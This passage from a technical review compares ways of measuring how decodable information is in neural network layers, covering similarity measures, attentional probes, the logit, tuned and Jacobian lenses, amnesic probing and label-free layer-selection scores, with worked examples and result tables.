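where C is the covariance matrix of the representation. The number a sets the penalty on large outputs, and b sets the penalty on large weights. The resulting predictions are Kz, where K = (1/M) R(aC + bI)⁻¹Rᵀ. For two representations with matrices K₁ and K₂, the agreement between the predictions is zᵀK₁K₂z. If the entries of z are random, uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the average agreement is

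E[zᵀK₁K₂z] = Tr(K₁K₂)

When scaled so that a representation's agreement with itself is 1, this measure equals linear CKA if a = 0 and the average squared correlation from CCA if b = 0.

The assumption about z makes the target for each input unrelated to the target for every other input, so two photographs of the same dog are as likely to have opposite targets as matching ones. Real properties are rarely like this. Manifold capacity is somewhat more realistic because it gives all the points in a group the same label.

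In the two-dimensional example, CCA gives the original and shrunken layers a similarity of 1, because it ignores any reversible linear change. CKA gives

(1 + s²) / √(2(1 + s⁴)) = 0.714, for s = 0.1

If the second layer dropped r₂, CKA would be 0.707, so CKA hardly distinguishes a layer in which Y is hard to read from one in which Y is missing. The score is also the same for a researcher who cares only about r₁, even though r₁ is equally easy to read from all three layers.

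### The bound on Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is a stricter comparison. It rotates and reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Harvey and colleagues relate it to the average squared difference d² between the two readouts. They first transform each representation to match the penalty on the decoder. If K₁ and K₂ each have a trace of 1, and p is the Procrustes distance between the transformed representations, then

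p⁴/ρ ≤ d² ≤ (4p² − p⁴)/ρ

where ρ is the participation ratio of K₁ − K₂, which roughly counts the directions over which the difference is spread.

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts are similar on average. The converse holds only when ρ is small. Suppose the Procrustes distance p is 1, out of a maximum of about 1.41. Then d² lies between 0.5 and 1.5 if ρ is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if ρ is 50. So when ρ is large, the two clouds can have clearly different shapes while their readouts nearly match.

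### Reorganising the neurons

Rotating a representation changes what every neuron responds to, but it leaves CKA and Procrustes distance unchanged. These measures therefore can't show how information is distributed across neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, demonstrated this by training networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They trained 20 networks in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra penalty that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike. Neurons in the ordinary networks typically responded to several digits, while those in the penalised networks specialised.

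They then compared both sets with ordinary networks. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in one network with the same distances in another. To compare how the neurons were organised, they treated each neuron as a point positioned by its responses and used Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare the shapes of the resulting point clouds.

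| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary training | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The specialised networks also relied on different neurons for different digits and averaged 28 percent accuracy on heavily blurred images, compared with 32 percent for the ordinary networks. With a penalty five times as strong, CKA fell to 0.94 and RSA to 0.90, so both measures detected some of the change.

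This is a good reason not to infer from a high CKA score that two networks work in the same way. But it is not evidence that CKA fails to measure decodability. Both sets of networks recognised digits about equally well, so a measure of decodability should give them similar scores. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had tied these measures to linear readouts. They also note that the penalty both clustered neurons and made individual neurons more selective, which makes it hard to say which change affected performance on blurred images.

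### Named properties and nonlinear ones

Researchers usually want to know how well one property, such as part of speech, can be decoded, and an average over random labels or targets doesn't measure that. Chun and colleagues narrow their approach to one property by fixing the labels, and Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target, z. But fixing z turns the calculation back into a penalised linear probe, with a and b to choose. A similarity score would still show only whether two readouts agree, not whether either is accurate.

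Linear capacity has a harder problem with properties whose values no flat boundary can separate. In the exclusive-or example, representation A determines Y completely, but the cone for Y fills the whole plane, so N* is 2 and the capacity is 1. A coin flip unrelated to A would get the same score. Linear capacity therefore doesn't distinguish information that needs a nonlinear decoder from information that is absent. Almudévar and Ortega showed that similarity scores also depend on which decoders are allowed.

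*Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (Mignacco, Chou and Chung, 2024) extends capacity to some nonlinear decoders. It divides the space with K fixed boundaries and allows a separate linear classifier in each region. One boundary is enough for the exclusive-or. If the bits are written as −1 and 1 and the space is split by the sign of X₁, X₂ alone determines Y in each half. For random points, each added boundary can double the capacity, up to 2ᴷ⁺¹. The extension also detected untangling in the early layers of deep networks, where linear capacity stays near its lower bound.

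The result now depends on the number of boundaries and where they are placed. In a test with four clouds of points, Mignacco and colleagues found a higher capacity with a boundary based on the clouds' centres than with a random one. Choosing the boundaries amounts to choosing a family of decoders, which V-information also requires.

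## The view that the network's own later layers are the right decoder

All the measures described so far require someone to choose a decoder. But the rest of the network already decodes a layer's output, and information that no later layer can extract doesn't affect what the network does. Several researchers have therefore tried to take the decoder from the network itself.

### Copying the component that reads the layer

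In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the representation. The researcher starts the probe with random weights and trains it to predict the property. This gives the V-information, where V is the set of functions the component could compute with some choice of weights. It measures how much information about the property the component could extract, but not how much it actually extracts.

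The reader at the last layer is linear, so the principle implies using an ordinary linear probe there, as Alain and Bengio did. Earlier layers of a transformer have two other kinds of reader, which are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward blocks, which are small neural networks with a hidden layer. The choice of reader matters in the exclusive-or example because a linear last layer could read Y only from representation B, which includes Y, while a feed-forward block could also compute it from the two bits in representation A.

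Copying a single component also avoids a problem with copying the whole network after a layer. A decoder that copied all of it could run the next layer with its existing weights and then do whatever the next layer's decoder would do. Its best possible loss would therefore be at least as low as that decoder's, so the measured information could never rise with depth, a defect that mutual information shares.

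Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that see several words at once. A head gives each pair of words i and j a score and converts the scores into weights:

α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j), w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_k exp(α_ik)

Here r_i is the representation of word i, and K and Q are matrices of learned weights. The "attentional probe" uses these weights to assign a probability to a whole dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on and one word to an artificial root:

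q(tree | R) = product of w_ij over the tree's links / sum of the same product over all possible trees

Suppose that in the sentence "Dogs bark", "dogs" gives a weight of 0.8 to "bark" and 0.2 to the root, while "bark" gives 0.3 to "dogs" and 0.7 to the root. The correct tree links "dogs" to "bark" and "bark" to the root, so the product of its weights is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The only other tree has a product of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The two products sum to 0.62, so the correct tree gets a probability of 0.56/0.62, or 90 percent, and the loss is 0.15 bits. For longer sentences, a theorem about graphs gives the sum without listing every tree.

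They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree on average. The probe could extract most of this from three language models:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

Results for Basque, Tamil and Turkish were similar, but the probe could not do this with an untrained copy of BERT. Unlike mutual information, the measure therefore reflects the effect of training. The probe's exact architecture also mattered, since it recovered at most 23 bits when K and Q had to be equal, as in a design inspired by earlier syntax probes.

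The percentages depend on the 31.2-bit figure, which came from training a larger network. A better network might have found more information, which would lower the percentages. Pimentel and colleagues also describe their result as an upper bound on what the component uses. That bound applies to only one head, and several heads and the layers after them might together extract more.

They then tested BERT's existing heads by putting their weights into the formula for trees. None produced anything close to a syntax tree. This doesn't show that BERT ignores syntax, because several heads might each handle part of it. A head of this kind could extract 28 bits, but it is still unknown whether any of BERT's heads do.

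### The logit lens

The attentional probe copies the network's architecture but needs new weights and labelled examples, whereas the logit lens needs neither. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies these numbers by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, W_U, to get a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the numbers from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

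The early layers usually gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network the guess was often reasonable, and later layers refined it. In a passage where the next words were "an autoregressive", an intermediate layer completed "aut" as "autoreceptor". The KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one fell fairly smoothly with depth.

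The lens also missed information that was there. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word rose to the top of the lens's predictions only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have kept enough information to copy the word, but in a form that the unembedding matrix couldn't decode.

The logit lens can work because each layer of a transformer adds something to its input instead of replacing it, which encourages the layers to share a format. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could instead rotate its representations at every layer. It could perform the same computation and lose no information, but the lens would produce nonsense. A linear probe would still do just as well, and so would the network's real later layers, which would be adapted to the rotation. A poor result from the logit lens may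 therefore mean only that a layer uses a different format from the final layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top guess was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over a large sample of text, the lens's token probabilities differed from the final layer's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final layers of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

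Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a translation from each layer's format to the last layer's:

p_lens = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and list of numbers b, "norm" is the network's own rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b, not the network's weights, to minimise the KL divergence between the network's final prediction and the lens's, averaged over many tokens. If the network's final prediction is 80 percent "cat" and 20 percent "dog", and the lens gives 50 percent to each, the loss is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. A loss of zero would mean that a linear translation of this layer was enough to reproduce the network's final prediction.

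The tuned lens is trained to match the network's own prediction, rather than the correct next word or a label assigned by a person. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the network hasn't learned, which removes one common worry about probes. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did and was much less biased towards particular tokens.

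Belrose and colleagues also looked for evidence, rarely available for ordinary probes, that the lens relied on the same information as the network. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. The sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. In a second test, on a smaller model, they replaced a layer's ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The lens's predictions tended to change in similar ways to the model's, somewhat more so for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

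The lens also gives a rough measure of difficulty. The "prediction depth" of a question is the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. Pythia 12B tended to take longer to learn questions with a greater prediction depth, with correlations ranging from 0.16 to 0.66 across the 11 tasks.

But the tuned lens measures how easily one can read the network's next prediction, and most questions about decodability concern other information, such as a word's part of speech. Barez and colleagues add that training the lens to match the final output may hide intermediate steps. If a model has to work out that the Eiffel Tower is in France before it can name that country's capital, a lens that has learned to output "Paris" early would not show "France".

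### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, aims to find such intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. Instead of training a translation to match the output, it calculates how the later layers respond to small changes. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

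1. Run the network on many prompts. For a token's representation h at one layer, calculate how a small change to each number in h would change each number in the last layer, both for that token and for later ones. This table of derivatives is called the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over prompts and positions to get a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply any new representation by J and apply the unembedding matrix:

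p = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The result shows which tokens the representation makes the network more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Researchers can also add a token's direction to a representation to make the network more likely to produce that token.

Barez and colleagues describe two main limits. The lens reads single tokens, so "photo" could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of another word. It also works best in the middle of a network, roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly repeat the output.

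Averaging also hides some information that the later layers can decode. Suppose they receive representation A and compute the exclusive-or by the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂. The derivative with respect to X₁ is 1 − 2X₂, which is 1 when X₂ is 0 and −1 when X₂ is 1. It averages to zero, as does the derivative with respect to X₂. The J-lens would therefore recover nothing about Y from A, even though the network computes Y correctly. If the later layers instead received representation B and copied its third entry, the derivative would always be 1 and the J-lens would recover Y. The J-lens is a linear summary of the later layers, so it can miss the same information that a linear probe misses.

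### Whether J-lens loudness predicts probe accuracy

If the J-lens shows what the network is ready to express, it might also show where a probe will succeed. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, a November 2026 study. They define the loudness of a property as the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives to words associated with it:

loudness(h) = log Σ p(v), for all tokens v in the property's word list

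The list for direction of movement started with a few words such as "right" and grew to several hundred tokens, including translations. Measuring loudness requires no labels or probe.

In the experiment, two open language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, guided an agent through grid mazes, writing out their reasoning before each move. To find out which move a model favoured at a given point, the researchers cut off its reasoning there, made it answer immediately, and used that answer (up, down, left or right) as the label. They picked the layer that was loudest on average (layer 15 in GPT-OSS and layer 27 in Qwen), then the loudest positions in each piece of reasoning. They trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and tested them on new reasoning.

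The fairest comparison uses probes trained on random positions, because loudness did not affect their training. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over the four directions, so guessing would score 25.

| Model | Probe | Loudest by J-lens | Loudest by logit lens | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Linear | 75.1 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | One hidden layer | 81.8 | 76.5 | 72.1 |
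| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Linear | 43.2 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One hidden layer | 52.8 | 46.9 | 39.6 |

Probes trained on the loudest J-lens positions did even better on such positions. On GPT-OSS, linear probes reached 80.0 percent and probes with a hidden layer reached 86.0 percent, but they did worse on random positions than probes trained on random positions.

To test whether loud positions were just those where the model had just written a word like "left", Dimofte and colleagues removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each. Accuracy still rose with loudness. They also tested probes on whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, a label that didn't come from the model's answer. For GPT-OSS, linear probes trained on loud positions were 60 percent accurate in the quietest tenth of positions and 91 percent accurate in the loudest. Probes with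 a hidden layer rose from 66 to 94 percent, where guessing would score 50. The loudness of words describing the grid, such as "wall", didn't predict how well probes could read direction, so the effect was not just that some positions contain more information about everything.

Loudness was much less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS, accuracy was nearly flat from layer 11 to layer 20. Linear probes did best at layer 17, scoring 81.8 percent, compared with 80.0 percent at the loudest layer. Choosing a layer near the middle would have worked about as well.

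The J-lens also couldn't read the direction itself. The move it ranked highest of the four was correct 26.6 percent of the time at GPT-OSS's loudest layer and 33.2 percent at Qwen's. The model seems to be working on directions at loud positions, but a trained probe is still necessary to find out which direction the model favours. Loudness therefore predicts decodability but can't replace a measure of it.

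The evidence covers one property in one kind of task, and the Qwen results come from only 52 pieces of reasoning. A second property, the contents of a given cell in the grid, gave no clear result because linear probes could barely read it anywhere. The method also needs a list of words for the property. Such a list is easy to write for directions but would be hard to write for something like how deeply a phrase is nested in a sentence.

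### Removing what a probe can read

A more direct way to learn what the later layers read is to remove some information and see whether they do worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property and deleted the directions it relied on. For a single direction w, this means replacing the representation h with

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

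They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until a linear probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They checked how well BERT's output layer could still predict words from the altered representations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94 percent.

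| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

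A linear probe could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information, however, harmed them far more than deleting random directions did, so the output layer seems to depend on part of speech, or on something closely related.

The result for dependency labels is less informative, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations leaves only 30, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. The finding about phrases also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for deleting random directions. The effect is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if BERT used the information.

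Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for predicting words. This is weak evidence, since they tested only six properties, and even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The probe accuracies are also hard to compare, because always guessing the most common label is right 86 percent of the time for named entities but 11 percent for dependency labels. The result for phrase boundaries is stronger evidence than the correlation. They also cite a study by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, which found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

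Deletion removes only what linear probes can find. When Elazar and colleagues deleted broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could read them again, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had apparently reconstructed the property from information that a linear probe couldn't read. A linear probe is therefore a poor stand-in for the rest of the network when it misses information that later layers can use. And if deleting a property doesn't hurt the network's performance, that doesn't prove the network ignores the property.

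### Why causal tests need a limit on the decoder too

When researchers measure effects on the output, the network's later layers serve as the decoder, but the researchers still have to decide which part of a representation stands for the property. The work on causal abstraction by Sutter and colleagues, described earlier for its theorem about arbitrarily complex alignment maps, shows how much this choice matters.

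Their test uses the map to swap in one variable's value from a different input, then runs the remaining layers. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

One experiment used a small network that took four objects as input and classified whether the first pair and the second pair were of the same kind (both matched or both unmatched). With linear maps, the score was much lower at the third layer than at the first, which suggested that the variables had become harder to access. With a flexible nonlinear map, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights.

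The same thing happened with language models on the task described earlier, naming who received an object. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet a flexible map could still align the algorithm with them. Evidently, a flexible map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complex they can be.

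Testing on unfamiliar material provides some protection, since the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Restricting the map to linear functions helps too, but even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task, so they may also have learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues note that research on probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never resolved it, and they advise deciding case by case.

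### Whether a measure of decodability should depend on use

People who want to explain a network's behaviour have a good reason to object to ordinary probes. A probe can find a direction that no later layer uses, and it can miss information that the later layers recover easily. A measure that ignores those layers therefore uses the wrong decoder for this purpose. Pimentel and colleagues (2022) make a moderate version of this argument. They require only that one of the network's components could use the information, even if none does.

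The opposing view is that whether a network uses information is a separate question from whether the information can be decoded, and that mixing the two makes decodability harder to define. Suppose two networks produce the same representation B, whose third entry encodes Y, but only the first network's later layers use that entry. A measure based on use would give B a high score in the first network and zero in the second, although a linear probe could decode Y from both. People outside the network may also decode its representations. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, and an intruder who obtained the representations could extract a person's medical history whether or not the model used it.

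The second view is more convincing as a definition, because it lets a researcher compare representations without first knowing what the network does with them. The view that the network's own later layers are the right decoder is better advice for studying the network itself. A researcher who follows it must still choose which component to use as the decoder, since an attention head, a feed-forward block and the unembedding matrix can all read the same layer and extract different amounts of information from it.

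## Whether the measures agree about which layers are easiest to read

Most probing papers use their scores to rank layers. Someone deciding which layer to monitor, or asking where a model processes grammar, cares more about which layer ranks highest than about its exact score. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly when it changes the ranking, which can happen even with two layers. In ELMo, accuracy and codelength rank layer 1 higher for part of speech, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher.

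### Subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it

Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity caused this conflict, because it is easier to read from ELMo's first layer. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to find out. The usual way to allow for a baseline B, such as a vector that only identifies the word, is to score it separately and subtract:

I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y)

Subtracting the baseline's score from a layer's score can mislead when the layer has lost some of the information in the baseline. Suppose Y has four equally likely labels, determined by two independent fair bits. The baseline contains the first bit, an early layer contains both, and a later layer contains only the second. A linear probe gets 2 bits about Y from the early layer, and 1 bit from either the later layer or the baseline. After subtraction, the early layer scores 1 bit and the later layer scores 0,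 even though the later layer contains the bit that the baseline lacks.

Conditional V-information measures what the representation adds for a probe that already has the baseline:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

Both layers in the example now score 1. Hewitt and colleagues estimate this score, the conditional V-information, by training one probe on the baseline concatenated with the representation and another on the baseline concatenated with zeros, then taking the difference between their losses.

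They used linear probes and took each network's own input layer as the baseline. The results for ELMo, in bits, were:

| Property | Subtracting: layer 1 | Subtracting: layer 2 | Conditioning: layer 1 | Conditioning: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad parts of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
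| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 ranks first whether the baseline is subtracted or conditioned on, but conditioning shrinks its lead on parts of speech from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or less. Much of layer 2's apparent weakness was therefore lost information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, though conditioning doesn't reverse the order as selectivity did. The sentiment row suggests some error in these figures, because layer 1 fell from 0.18 with subtraction to 0.17 with conditioning. Conditioning should never give the lower value, since a probe that has both inputs can ignore the baseline. The remaining gap of 0.01 bits on detailed parts of speech may be no larger than the error.

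The change was more striking in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its input layer. Part-of-speech information declined in the later layers when measured by subtraction but lasted much deeper into the network when measured by conditioning, so the later layers mainly lost information that the input layer already supplied. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

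A researcher using subtraction might conclude that RoBERTa's upper layers lose grammatical information, while one using conditioning would conclude that those layers keep the information gained from context. Both sets of measurements can be correct. Subtraction is more useful when you plan to decode from one layer alone, and conditioning is more useful when you want to know what the network has added to its input.

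### Selectivity and plain accuracy on the same layers

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared two scores on ten language models. They trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of words, such as how often a word occurs, or how concrete or pleasant people find it. One score was R², the share of variance explained on new words, and the other was selectivity, which they defined as R² minus the R² of a probe trained after shuffling the property values among the words.

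In the five encoder models, which like BERT use the context on both sides of a word, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 29.66 percent of cases by plain R² but only 7.41 percent by selectivity. In the five decoder models, which process text from left to right, both figures were below 1 percent.

The disagreement in the encoders may come from overfitting. Nobody can predict shuffled values for new words, so the best possible R² on them is about zero, and a negative value means that the probe has overfitted. The shuffled scores here ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity is the real R² minus the shuffled R², so a layer gains selectivity when its probe overfits more. A layer with an R² of 0.60 and a shuffled R² of −0.05 has a selectivity of 0.65, but a layer with 0.55 and −0.20 has 0.75 and ranks higher. With more words or stronger regularisation, the shuffled scores would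 approach zero and the two rankings would converge. Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences repeat words from the training data and a probe can raise its score by memorising them.

How a word's representation was obtained also mattered. When Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the model a word on its own, the best layers tended to come later. When they averaged the word's representation over 50 sentences, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 percent of its peak through large parts of the network. The order in which properties peaked was more stable than the layer at which any one of them peaked. With averaged representations, word frequency peaked earlier than concreteness or emotional tone in both kinds of model.

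### Whether selectivity and information gain choose the same probes

Zhu and Rudzicz compared selectivity with the information gain that Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020. Both subtract a control, but selectivity randomises the labels, while in this comparison information gain randomises the representations. If one measures both in cross-entropy, each equals the following, up to a constant:

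I(Y;R) + KL(control probe) − KL(real probe)

They conclude that the two criteria are equivalent when the randomisation is good. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which isn't true of Hewitt and Liang's original control task, where the word determines the tag.

Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes for parts of speech on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by information gain, measured in cross-entropy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These correlations are weak, since identical rankings would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones a correlation of 0. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless write that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy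 versions of the same criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But those correlations are weak too, which suggests that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy reorders the probes almost completely.

The two criteria favoured similar broad choices, such as small probes with a slight penalty on large weights. The experiment compared probes rather than layers, so it doesn't show whether the criteria would rank a network's layers the same way.

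### Scores that need no labels

Training a probe at every layer requires labels for every property, so several groups have looked for a score that predicts the best layer from unlabelled text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

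Ten of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification, for which the benchmark trains a simple classifier. Most of the others, such as grouping articles by subject or judging how similar two sentences are, compare the vectors directly. A layer does well on those only if it already places similar texts close together, whereas a probe could learn to ignore irrelevant directions. A probe would therefore not always decode a given property best from the layer with the best average score.

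Skean and colleagues compared the task scores with several label-free metrics. The central one is matrix-based entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along the i-th principal direction. Variation spread evenly over eight directions gives 3 bits, and over two directions 1 bit. They calculated it across the tokens of one prompt and across the averages of many prompts. They also measured curvature, the average angle by which the representations turn from one token to the next. Three further metrics, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test whether a prompt's representation survives random typing errors.

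The measures that tracked the task scores most closely were DiME, curvature and InfoNCE in Pythia-410M, and LiDAR and the entropy across prompts in BERT. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Pythia-410M has only 24 layers and neighbouring layers resemble each other. Almost any quantity that rises or falls smoothly towards the middle of the network would correlate with scores that peak there.

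Researchers also disagree about whether high entropy indicates that a layer is easy to read. In Pythia, entropy dipped in the middle layers, where task scores were often highest. *Layer by Layer* explains this as the network discarding noise. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) instead looks for layers with high entropy. By that rule, the best layer is around the 27th in Llama-3.1-8B and the 28th in Qwen3-4B, both well past the middle. The rule needed an extra condition to exclude the first half of the network, because Llama's entropy was high at the first layer too.

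In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested such scores as practical rules for choosing a layer. The table gives results for 383 combinations of encoder model, task and setup. Effective rank roughly counts the directions that carry variation. Intrinsic dimension estimates a similar quantity from distances between neighbouring points, and IsoScore measures how evenly the points fill the space.

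| Rule for choosing the layer | Chose one of the best three layers | Gain over the last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the last layer | 38.9% | 0.00 |
| Highest effective rank | 42.8% | 0.45 |
| Entropy | 39.7% | −0.29 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 34.7% | −0.90 |
| IsoScore | 35.2% | −2.07 |
| Combined index | 51.7% | 1.20 |
| Best layer according to labelled probes | 100% | 3.00 |

Most single scores did worse than always taking the last layer. The combined index, which adds up several properties of the geometry, did better, but it also includes a preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the network. Without that preference, its gain fell from 1.20 to 0.73 points, so part of the gain came from favoring the depth where good layers usually are.

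The best layer also depended on how Batra and colleagues reduced the token representations to one. When they averaged over all the tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1 percent of runs. When they used only a special marker token that represents the whole input, it was in the last third in 66.8 percent of runs.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) say in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* that evidence from different layer-wise measures has "rarely been brought together". They applied three geometric measures to 31 models: how far the main directions move between layers, how many nearest neighbours each text keeps, and how closely a layer's grouping of texts matches the last layer's. All three helped predict which embedding models would do well on a benchmark. When they used the measures to choose which layers to delete, only the grouping measure did better than random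 choice at the two larger budgets, 15 and 20 percent of the layers.

A score computed without labels cannot be used to identify the layer where a particular property is easiest to read, because the score for a given set of texts is the same for every property. If word frequency is easiest to read in an early layer and emotional tone in a late one, a single ranking of the layers must be wrong about at least one of them.

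### Predicting the representation from the property

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the representation from a set of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the word. It is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and its score is the unexplained variance:

UV = squared prediction error / total squared variation = 1 − R²

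One way to measure a group of features' contribution is to fit the probe with every feature, then remove that group and fit it again. The rise in unexplained variance is what the group contributes beyond the others. This puts different features on one scale, unlike decoding accuracy. In the speech model wav2vec2, for example, ordinary probes decoded the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. Yet at every layer, removing speaker information raised the unexplained variance less than removing information about speech sounds did.

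The gap was widest in a version of the model that Shen and colleagues had trained to recognise speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers with above-baseline accuracy, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Without information about the speaker, the reconstruction probe explained almost none of the variance.

The earlier example of a shrunken direction shows how both results can be true. A linear probe decodes Y = r₂ perfectly from both (r₁, r₂) and (r₁, 0.1r₂), but Y accounts for half of the total variance across both entries in the first layer and 0.01/1.01, or about 1 percent, in the second. The encoding probe measures how much of a layer's variance a property accounts for, so its score can be low even when the property is easy to decode.

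Shen and colleagues also used the method to separate correlated properties. Ordinary probes for grammar may succeed just by recognising the word. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when the probe kept fastText vectors for the words, though removing the word vectors made it worse by a larger amount. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode grammar beyond what the words alone explain.

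That conclusion depends on how well the word vectors capture word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from these vectors with only 62.8 percent accuracy, while the simple dictionary described earlier labels 86 percent of English words correctly in another dataset. Some of the contribution credited to grammar may therefore be information about the word that a linear regression couldn't extract from the fastText vectors. Using one-hot word vectors would be a stricter test.

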